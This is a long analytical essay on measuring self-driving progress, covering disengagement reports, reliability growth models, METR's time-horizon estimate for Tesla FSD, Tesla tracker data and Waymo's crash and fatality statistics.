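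Two research papers tested such models while the trend was still rising. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) used Waymo's and Cruise's reports up to 2017 to compare the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz models. The Gompertz model, an S-shaped curve, assumes that testers find few failures at first, more as they gain experience, and fewer again as the faults run out.

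The Musa-Okumoto model fitted much better, with a standard error less than half as large for Waymo and a third as large for Cruise. Merkel then fitted the models to the first two thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the rest. The Gompertz model failed because the fitting program couldn't find a plausible curve. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts were broadly right, with slightly too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. The test was easier for Waymo because it drove relatively few of its California miles in the last third of the months.

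Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used a software package to run eight forecasting models on Waymo's data rather than rely on one. They describe the data as covering 51 months and 528 disengagements. The filings give only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results. After every disengagement, each model forecast the distance to the next one.

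Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. This bias can be measured because each model gives a probability for each possible distance to the next disengagement. For example, a model might give a 10% chance of a disengagement within the next 500 miles. If 30% of past disengagements came within the distance to which the model had assigned a 10% chance, the model is too optimistic.

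Recalibration uses this record to correct later forecasts. In the example, it changes a forecast probability of 10% to 30%. Zhao and colleagues found that recalibration removed most of the bias from most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. Four of the five corrected models then roughly agreed. After the 400th disengagement, these four were generally more accurate than the fifth, Goel-Okumoto, which was still too optimistic.

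The best estimate at the end of the data was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the failure rate is constant, that means an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, and Waymo's average for 2018 was 11,017. This would be an impressive forecast if the data ended in 2017, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. Its 51 months of data should include 2018, but its total of 528 disengagements equals the sum of Waymo's counts for 2015 to 2017. If the data did include 2018, the models only described the latest rate correctly and did not forecast it.

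A growth model is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Zhao and colleagues warn that the latest software change could depart from the trend, even greatly raising the failure rate, and that a model would not reflect the change until the next failure. Waymo's new vehicle in 2021 was such a departure, and no model calibrated on data up to 2018 could have predicted it.

### When a better car gets a worse figure

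A company's average distance between disengagements can fall while its cars improve on every type of road, if it shifts its driving to harder roads. Suppose a company averages 20,000 miles between disengagements in the suburbs and 4,000 in the city, and does 90% of its driving in the suburbs. Its overall average is about 14,300 miles. A year later, its cars have improved by 50% in both places, to 30,000 miles in the suburbs and 6,000 in the city, but it now does 80% of its driving in the city. Its overall average falls by half, to about 7,100 miles.

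Companies change where and in what conditions they test their cars. Waymo wrote in 2019 that it looked for places that challenged its cars, and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems to solve. Merkel expected testing to start in a narrow range of conditions and move on to worse weather, heavier traffic and poorer roads. He also noted that Waymo was moving much of its testing to Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports. Fixing faults found in Arizona or in simulation probably improved the cars in California without adding to the mileage there.

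Deployment has the same effect, because once a company trusts its cars enough to carry paying passengers, those miles no longer count, and only the driving that still needs testing remains in the data. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and by September 2025 it was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California. Its 3.3 million test miles in 2025 are therefore a small and probably unusual sample of its driving. Waymo's failure to beat its 2020 figure is weak evidence that its cars had stopped improving, and crash rates without a driver are a better measure.

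The figure can also improve without the car becoming safer. Zhao and colleagues point out that better software probably makes test drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so they may miss some moments when they should take over. This reduces the number of disengagements but makes testing more dangerous. Merkel adds that if regulators used the rate to decide who gets a permit, companies might be tempted to tell their drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

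Comparing companies is even harder. In 2025 Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646, according to Consumer Watchdog. Taken literally, these figures would make Zoox's cars about three times as reliable as Waymo's. Nuro's average had been 2,044 miles the year before, and Consumer Watchdog treated the decline as evidence that its cars weren't ready for passengers. That may be right, but harder tests could also have lowered the average. The California DMV stated that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology. The companies disliked the reports, and Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes one chief executive who called them "woefully inadequate".

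### What one company's trend can show

These objections apply less to a single company that keeps its reporting rules stable. If a company reports only one in forty of its disengagements every year, its range is always overstated by a factor of forty, but the growth factor and doubling time are unaffected. Changes in the fraction reported, the roads, the vehicle or the drivers' instructions would affect the comparison between years.

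Waymo's first four years come closest to meeting this condition. Without any improvement, Waymo would have had to hide eight out of nine disengagements or find roads nine times as easy to report a ninefold increase. Companies faced legal penalties for inaccurate reports, as Merkel notes, and Waymo described its driving as getting harder over this period, so the improvement was almost certainly real. Its exact rate is doubtful, however, and much of the improvement came from fewer faults in the car's own systems.

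If a company's range grows even as it keeps moving to harder roads, its vehicles have probably improved more than the growth indicates, unless its drivers have become less careful. A fall in range is ambiguous until the company explains what it changed.

California ended the reports with regulations adopted on 28 April 2026 because, in the DMV's view, they had not provided "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report malfunctions that make a test driver take over, driverless cars stranded in traffic, crashes and total miles, and most of these duties also apply to deployed vehicles. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. Hard braking is defined as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second in speed, so nobody has to judge whether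 the event mattered. But a precautionary takeover from a car with no malfunction no longer counts, so the new figures can't be used to extend Waymo's series beyond 2025.

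## Tesla's supervised driving as a time horizon

California's reports don't cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while the owner watches the road, but some owners log their own takeovers. In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used these records to put driving on the same scale as programming and mathematics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months, slightly faster than Brooks's two-year line but much slower than AI's progress on software.

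### From miles to minutes

METR had previously measured time horizons on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. The 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. In the new study, METR examined whether other domains followed a similar trend.

For most domains METR used existing tests, with estimates of how long each task takes a person, and fitted a curve in which an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. Driving has no such list of tasks, so METR used a different method:

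1. It took the average distance between disengagements for each version of Tesla's software from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects owners' reports, and dropped versions with few city or highway miles.
2. It gave city and highway miles equal weight, so that a version wouldn't look better just because its users spent more time on highways.
3. It converted miles into time, assuming 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. A mile then takes two minutes in the city and one on the highway, so an even mix takes 1.5 minutes a mile, or 40 miles an hour.
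4. It multiplied the result by ln 2, about 0.69, which converts a mean into a 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant.

For example, a version that averages 31 miles between disengagements runs for about 46 minutes between them, so its 50% horizon is about 32 minutes.

A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in a driverless car, and the horizon for 99% success in the example is only 28 seconds. But if the failure rate is constant during a drive, every horizon is a fixed fraction of the mean time between failures, so the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% one. The assumed speeds don't affect the doubling time either.

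The choice of event affects the horizon much more. The tracker's volunteers call a disengagement critical if it involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ordinary disengagements include those for wrong lanes, awkward merges and courtesy to other drivers. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the latest public version went about 340 miles between critical disengagements. Under METR's conversion, this gives a horizon of nearly six hours, 11 times as long as in the example.

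### Twenty months against two to six

METR found that Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or a factor of 1.5. On tests of software, mathematics and scientific reasoning, AI models' horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For AI agents that operate a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. A tenfold gain takes 5.5 years at Tesla's rate and seven to 20 months at the rates for software and reasoning.

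METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but for driving this is weak evidence of exponential growth. The tracker's records start in late 2021, and at 0.6 doublings a year, there were only about two doublings by July 2025. Over two doublings, an exponential and a straight line differ by at most about 25%, which noise in the volunteers' reports could easily hide. METR also fitted its trends only to systems that had beaten all earlier ones, so a version that performed worse than its predecessor would not lower the fitted trend.

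The gap between driving and software may exist partly because METR measured driving in real use and every other domain with benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train AI systems on them, and researchers may tend to write benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. METR didn't know whether AI systems merely have shorter horizons on real tasks than on benchmark tasks, or whether those horizons also grow more slowly.

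METR also warned that owners may use FSD only where they expect it to work. As with California's reports, this would distort the doubling time only if the owners' habits changed.

The bigger problem, according to METR, was that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed to compare them. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR was unsure how to interpret this. The figures in California's reports don't solve the problem, because Waymo counted only the takeovers it judged necessary for safety. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's product.

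### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has an explanation for why progress in driving might be exponential and still feel slow. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called this progress a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

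Suppose the task is a 10-mile trip. A car that succeeds 90% of the time has a mean range of about 95 miles, one that succeeds 99% of the time has a range of about 1,000 miles, and 99.9% corresponds to about 10,000. Each nine therefore multiplies the range by ten. If a team works at a constant pace and each nine takes w years, the range after t years is

r(t) = r₀ × 10^(t/w)

With constant effort, range grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.30 × w. Passengers may barely notice the later nines of reliability, because going from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in every hundred trips, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work and prevents fewer than one.

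The argument depends on whether work is measured in repairs or in miles driven. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each nine takes the same number of repairs, which agrees with Karpathy, but ten times as many miles as the last. Progress would therefore slow for a small test fleet. Tesla's customers drive far more than any test fleet, so it may be a long time before a shortage of failures to study limits Tesla.

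Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there. Two nines in five years is a doubling every nine months, and three nines is a doubling every six. At METR's rate, five years would bring an eightfold gain, or 0.9 of a nine. His recollection implies progress two to three times as fast as METR's.

Both figures may be right, because Karpathy left Tesla in 2022, soon after the tracker's records begin. He was speaking loosely and didn't say how long the task was or what counted as a failure. He also led the work at an early stage, when a few fixes can remove a large share of the failures. If the two figures measure the same thing, though, either Tesla's effort declined or the later nines took more work than the earlier ones, which would contradict his rule.

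His experience with demonstrations fits the constant-failure model well. In about 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, which drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. But a car with a mean range of 100 miles completes a 10-mile drive nine times out of ten. If each tenfold gain took ten years, such a car would need another 40 years to reach a mean range of a million miles. Even at his own rate for Tesla, it would need seven to ten years.

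### The tracker's data up to 2026

Tesla does not publish its disengagements, so the volunteers' records are the main public evidence on newer versions. Elias Martinez, one of the first testers of FSD, runs the tracker. According to Hetzner, owners log problems on the car's screen as they drive, and the site recognises the top contributors every week.

In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the tracker showed "exponential improvement", pointing to 723 highway miles between disengagements for version 13, far more than for version 12. Two versions are too few to establish an exponential trend. Electrek (2025) objected that version 13 had just brought the neural network already used in the city to highways, a long-delayed change that could happen only once. Fortune (2025) reported that the city figure had risen from 21 miles to 40, and that the highway gain looked more linear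 without the versions from before the change.

Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the records of 387 testers up to June 2026:

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | City only | Drives without a critical disengagement | Drives without any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
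| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

Between versions 13.2 and 14.3, the distance between critical disengagements roughly quadrupled. It grew as fast in the city as overall, so a shift to easier highway driving doesn't explain the gain. Quadrupling would take 40 months at METR's rate, but this took less time, since version 13.2 only reached the public around December 2024.

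Over the same period, the share of drives with at least one disengagement of any kind rose from 20% to 36%. If the average drive length didn't change and disengagements were equally likely at every point in a drive, the distance between them halved. METR's horizon uses all disengagements, so Tesla may have regressed by that measure. Roth attributes the decline to a single build, 14.3.2, which brought back needless braking and navigation errors, and reports a recovery in the next build. But by the same calculation, even version 14.2, which preceded the faulty build, went only about 19% further between disengagements than version 13.2.

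The measured distance fell sharply after version 14.1, which Tesla had released only to early-access users. Tesla then offered version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars as a free trial. Roth concludes that the software did not get worse and that the 9,263 miles for version 14.1 came from too few drives to be reliable. He notes that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed, from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, about the same factor as the fall in distance.

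Roth also rejects the idea that inexperienced users lowered the average, because excluding testers with under 50 miles changes the share of drives by at most half a percentage point. But for version 14.1, the two shares are 0.2% and 0.6%, which differ by a factor of three.

He may still be right about the sample, but his confidence interval for version 14.1 doesn't support his argument. He describes it as extremely wide, but in the data behind his chart it runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. At a constant failure rate, an interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles, far more than a few hundred volunteers could have driven. His comparison of individual drivers is more persuasive. Of the 17 testers with usable records for both versions 13 and 14, 12 did at least as well with version 14.

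### Whether the 20-month rate held

Roth fitted an exponential to six values for miles between critical disengagements, from 128 in 2022 to 1,950 in June 2026, and found a doubling time of 0.97 years, or about 12 months. Roth gave each point twice the weight of the one before and dated version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, although Hetzner reports that Tesla released it in May 2025. Correcting this date and the date of the last point hardly changes the result, but giving all six points equal weight increases the doubling time to about 16 months.

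The distance grew unevenly, so neither number describes a steady rate. If Roth's date for the first point is right, the distance took more than three years to rise from 128 to 395 miles, doubling about every 25 months. It then grew nearly fivefold in about a year, mostly when version 14 arrived.

Counting nines gives a similar picture. The share of drives without a critical disengagement first passed 90% in November 2022. It was 88.6% in August 2025, so by this measure there had been no lasting gain in almost three years. It passed 99% in December 2025, then fell to 98.2% by May 2026. Going from the first nine (90%) to the second (99%) took about three years, slower than Karpathy remembered but faster than METR's rate.

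No source shows whether the 20-month rate held. Updating METR's estimate would require the distance between disengagements of all kinds for each new version, separately for city and highway driving, but Roth gives only the share of drives without a disengagement. Critical disengagements became rarer faster than METR's rate would predict, while disengagements overall probably improved more slowly or not at all. Critical disengagements matter more for safety, but METR's 20-month figure was not an estimate of how fast they were declining.

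The difference has a large effect on forecasts. Roth puts the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers at about 48,000 miles between critical disengagements, based on 30,000 miles in the city. That is 4.6 doublings above Tesla's 1,950. Tesla would get there around the beginning of 2031 at Roth's rate and in early 2034 at METR's. Roth's own range of 2030 to 2033 is surprisingly narrow, because his distance forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 100 by 2032. That is 6.6 doublings, or more than six years at his rate.

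### Long drives without a takeover

In August 2026 a Tesla owner named David Moss reached 25,000 miles without a manual disengagement. If the average range was 1,950 miles and the failure rate was constant, about one attempt in 370,000 would get that far. But many owners are making such attempts, and the longest of a million would average about 28,000 miles, so the record doesn't prove that the average range is longer than 1,950 miles.

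The record also depends on what the driver tolerates. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* explains that Tesla's cars count these streaks, and that taking over at the destination doesn't end one. One of Moss's videos shows the car driving over a huge pothole and past a do-not-enter sign. Other owners have found ways to regain control without ending a streak, such as unbuckling the seat belt or pressing the park button while the car is moving. A streak therefore measures how far the car drives before the driver chooses to take over in a way the car counts, and owners who want a record have a reason to tolerate more errors.

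### Tesla's driverless service and version 15

Tesla's safety figures describe the car and its driver together. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, compared with 660,164 miles for the average American driver. Nobody has independently audited these numbers. The supervised distance is about 3,000 times the 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, partly because drivers intervene in time and partly because many of those disengagements happen in situations that would not have led to a crash. Without knowing how much each factor contributes, one can't infer how often FSD would crash unsupervised.

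A service without drivers removes this problem. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with about ten cars and a human safety monitor in each. The following month, according to Hetzner, a monitor had to stop one of the cars at a railway crossing as a train approached. By August 2026, the fleet still had only about two dozen cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*). In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and in November it extended Cybercab rides to Dallas (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*).

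Tesla counted nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* describes a service in parts of six metropolitan areas that mostly keeps to slower roads and avoids highways. In the San Francisco area, every car still has a safety driver. Even if the driverless cars had no major collisions, 2 million miles would only rule out a mean range below about 670,000 miles, almost exactly Tesla's figure for the average American driver. Tesla also planned to let some customers' cars drive unsupervised from around the second quarter of 2027, but only within its service zones.

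In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15, which it said had reduced the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. At METR's rate, a 25-fold improvement would take almost eight years. Tesla didn't define a critical intervention or say which version was the baseline. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate that the claim would mean roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, about 25 times the tracker's figure for version 14.

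Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that the improvement shows up only over millions of miles, but the tracker's volunteers could check for it in far fewer. If version 15 were no better than version 14, they would have less than a 5% chance of driving 6,000 miles without a critical disengagement. About 150,000 miles without one would support the full claim of a 25-fold improvement, provided the volunteers kept driving on the same kinds of road and taking over for the same reasons.

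## Waymo's driverless miles

Tesla's driverless service reached 2 million miles in September 2026, when Waymo was driving that far about every four days. Mileage measures how much people use the cars. The distance between crashes is a better measure of how well the cars drive. Waymo's mileage grew exponentially for years, which makes it look like the best candidate for a Moore's law in driving. From October 2023 to June 2026, however, the distance between crashes with injuries barely changed, while total mileage doubled about every six months.

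### How fast the mileage grew

Waymo counts rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, put the total at 7.14 million by the end of October 2023. Waymo's safety page gives 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The total therefore grew 38-fold, or 5.2 doublings in 32 months, which is a doubling time of 6.1 months. The totals in between show that growth slowed throughout:

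| End of | Total rider-only miles | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 0.93 million | |
| October 2023 | 7.14 million | 3.4 months |
| December 2024 | 50.0 million | 5.0 months |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 6.7 months |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 7.0 months |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 8.1 months |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 10.1 months |

The rows for 2022 and 2024 are sums of the yearly mileages in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study. The next three figures come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Chowdhry (2026, in *Waymo*), and an earlier edition of Waymo's safety page.

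By 2026 Waymo's cumulative mileage was growing almost linearly, with 49.9 million miles added in the first quarter and 50.7 million in the second. This slowdown is hard to see in a cumulative total, which keeps rising even when quarterly mileage is flat. At 50.7 million miles a quarter, the next doubling would take 16 months and the one after that 32. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that Waymo had passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo would have reached that total in August at the second-quarter pace, so his statement doesn't show whether growth had picked up again.

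Growth in rides slowed too. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million a week by early 2026 if the rate continued. A 25-fold increase in 23 months is a doubling about every five months, so the two doublings from 250,000 to a million would have taken about ten months, as projected. But according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), Waymo reported only a little over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, which means the doubling time had roughly tripled.

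Waymo's growth is limited by how much investors will fund, as well as by its technology. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Infobae reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles are driven without passengers. The total amount of driving also limits how long Waymo's growth can continue. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, some 16,000 times Waymo's pace in mid-2026. If that pace doubled every 6.1 months, Waymo would be driving every mile in the country by 2033.

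### Miles between injury crashes

Unlike the takeovers in California's disengagement reports, crashes don't depend on a test driver's judgement, and federal rules require Waymo to report them. Waymo's main measure counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023. That is four crashes in 7.14 million miles, or one every 1.8 million miles. For all of Waymo's driving up to June 2026, the rate was 0.67 per million miles, with 183 crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. If the average distance between injury crashes had grown as fast as Waymo's total mileage, it would have reached 68 million miles.

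Waymo's rate of injury crashes in the latest quarter doesn't look much different from its average over all years, which could have concealed a recent improvement. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the figures up to March. Comparing them with the June figures implies 23 to 33 injury crashes in the second quarter of 2026 (rounding prevents a more exact number), or one every 1.5 to 2.2 million miles. If the distance between injury crashes had grown as fast as the mileage, Waymo would have had about one that quarter.

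The central figures show no growth in distance, but the 2023 figure is weak because it rests on four crashes, which are compatible with a true distance anywhere from 0.7 to 6.6 million miles. The most generous reading takes the bottom of that interval for 2023 and the top of the range for 2026. The distance would then have tripled in 32 months, doubling about every 19 months, which is close to METR's estimate for Tesla.

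A steady crash rate could still mean better driving if the roads got harder. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Data up to | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 80% | |
| December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

The December figures are from Waymo (2026). In June 2026 human drivers had an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars drove more than five times as far between such crashes. That is impressive, but Waymo's advantage over human drivers has hardly changed since 2023. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo emphasised the "consistency of safety performance" in its June update.

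Even the small rise from 80% to 82% may come from a change of method. In October 2024, Waymo began to weight the human crash rate by the districts where its cars drive (Waymo, 2025). These are mostly dense areas with more crashes, so the human injury rate rose by 29%. Raising the 2023 benchmark by the same percentage would turn the original 80% into about 84%. At the same time, Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash, which added six earlier crashes to its count. If some of them happened before November 2023, the early record was worse than it looked, and the cars have improved somewhat more than these figures suggest.

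The last column of the table seems to show steady progress, though the increase from 57 to 90 million miles per serious crash between December 2025 and June 2026 is not strong evidence of improvement. The percentages imply that Waymo had a total of three crashes with serious injury or death by both dates, so the distance per crash rose only because the cars kept driving without another. At the rate up to December, Waymo had about a one in six chance of driving the next 100 million miles without such a crash. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and some recent reports may have been missing.

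### An independent count

Because companies have had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, Teoh and colleagues used a different method: they read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

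Their figures by year offer the best evidence that the cars were improving:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 9.1 million | 40.0 million |
| Crashes worth reporting to the police | 16 | 47 |
| Miles per such crash | 570,000 | 850,000 |
| Of these, crashes with a known injury | 6 | 8 |
| Miles per crash with a known injury | 1.5 million | 5.0 million |

The distance between all reportable crashes grew by half, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The distance between injury crashes more than tripled, a rate equivalent to doubling every seven months and nearly as fast as the mileage grew. Chance is a less likely explanation for that increase, but the figure depends on 14 crashes. Another seven crashes have no record of whether anyone was hurt. If all seven happened in 2024 and caused injuries, the increase falls to 75%. Waymo's own broader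 count also doesn't show such growth continuing through 2026.

The same study suggests why the distance between crashes can't keep doubling for long. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes. If Waymo had prevented all ten and nothing else had changed, the distance between crashes would have grown by 19%, about a quarter of one doubling. Any larger gain has to come from avoiding other people's mistakes. Waymo's cars may already do this to some extent. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. But Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes, and a stationary car can't avoid every collision.

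Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 cars, 31 had no occupants, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. If the share of empty miles rises, the injury rate will tend to fall without any change in the driving. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem because airbags go off whether or not the car has passengers. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries, so empty cars probably don't explain most of its advantage.

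CleanTechnica objected that the average human-driven car is older than Waymo's and lacks modern safety equipment. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap.

### Where the cars can drive

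All these rates apply only to the places and conditions where Waymo operates. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways, where the company had driven too few miles for a fair test. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

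Before Waymo opens a new city to the public, human drivers map the streets and specialists then test the cars, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo operated in 15 American cities by October 2026 and planned to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. A limited service area lets a company choose roads its cars can handle, so a good crash rate there doesn't predict the rate somewhere else.

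In an unusual situation, a car can also contact a remote human agent for information about its surroundings. Waymo says an outside audit confirmed that this still counts as autonomous driving. But the distance between crashes includes miles driven with an agent's help, so it doesn't measure how far a car can drive unaided. The distance a car drives before first requesting help would be shorter and would better show how independent the cars have become.

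### How many miles it takes to prove a fatality rate

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that even Waymo has trouble measuring them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to prove a given fatality rate. At a constant failure rate of F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is

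e^(−F × n)

To be confident to degree C that the true rate is below F, one needs a distance that a fleet with rate F would survive with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this would require about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, while Waymo's fleet as of mid-2026 would take 16 months.

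Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, did a similar calculation when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He rounded the requirement to 300 million miles, assumed five to seven miles a ride, and concluded that Waymo would need about 20 years without a fatality. Waymo passed 300 million miles in less than three and a half years. Koopman had stated that he was assuming current deployment rates, but use was growing exponentially. Exponential extrapolation later predicted Waymo's mileage equally poorly.

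The formula applies only if nobody dies. Each fatal crash increases the required distance, because the fleet must then drive far enough to rule out that the crash was typical. In general, the required distance is the one over which a fleet with the human rate would have that few fatal crashes or fewer only 5% of the time. The factor of 3 becomes 4.74 after one fatal crash, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

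The choice of human rate matters just as much. The national figure counts deaths on all roads, including freeways. In Teoh and colleagues' data for Waymo's areas, without freeways, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. This is about twice the national rate, so it takes half as many miles to beat:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat the national rate | Miles needed to beat the rate in Waymo's areas |
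|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million | 136 million |
| One | 435 million | 215 million |
| Two | 578 million | 286 million |
| Three | 711 million | 352 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to December 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. But its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three crashes can have been fatal by June 2026, not counting any without a police report. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's fatal crash rate would be below the local rate with 95% confidence if there was at most one fatal crash, but not if there were two or three.

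The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate over the whole distance, but Koopman points out that any software update can introduce a new defect.

Showing that a crash rate is falling takes far more data than measuring the rate itself. If a fleet drove equal distances in two periods and its crashes fell by half, it would need about 28 crashes in the first period and 14 in the second for the difference to be statistically significant. Waymo has one injury crash every 1.5 million miles and reaches 28 in less than a quarter, so a doubling of the distance between injury crashes would soon be obvious. But even if its cars had fatal crashes as often as human drivers in the same areas, 28 of them would take about 1.3 billion miles, or more than six years at the pace of mid-2026. If the cars were five times as safe as those drivers, the first period would take over 30 years, and the second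 would take as long again. Nobody could therefore have shown by 2026 that the distance between fatal crashes was doubling every year or two.

### The forecast for Cruise

In an online discussion in August 2023, one AI forecaster found the spread of self-driving cars underwhelming but said that even a yearly doubling of the number of cars would be a reason to reconsider. Another then cited data showing that Cruise's cumulative miles were growing about tenfold a year. The first concluded that robotaxis would reach a million rides a day in 2025.

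In October 2023, Cruise stopped its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors ended funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and Cruise gave no rides in 2025.

The rapid growth in Cruise's mileage made some accident more likely, though the mileage chart couldn't have predicted this particular one. If a company's total mileage grows tenfold a year, the latest twelve months contain 90% of its miles and, at a constant crash rate, 90% of its crashes. Of the 41 driverless Cruise crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting to the police, 38 happened in 2023. The number of chances for a disaster therefore grew exponentially too, and a single disaster can end a programme. Teoh and colleagues also cite Uber, which stopped its tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

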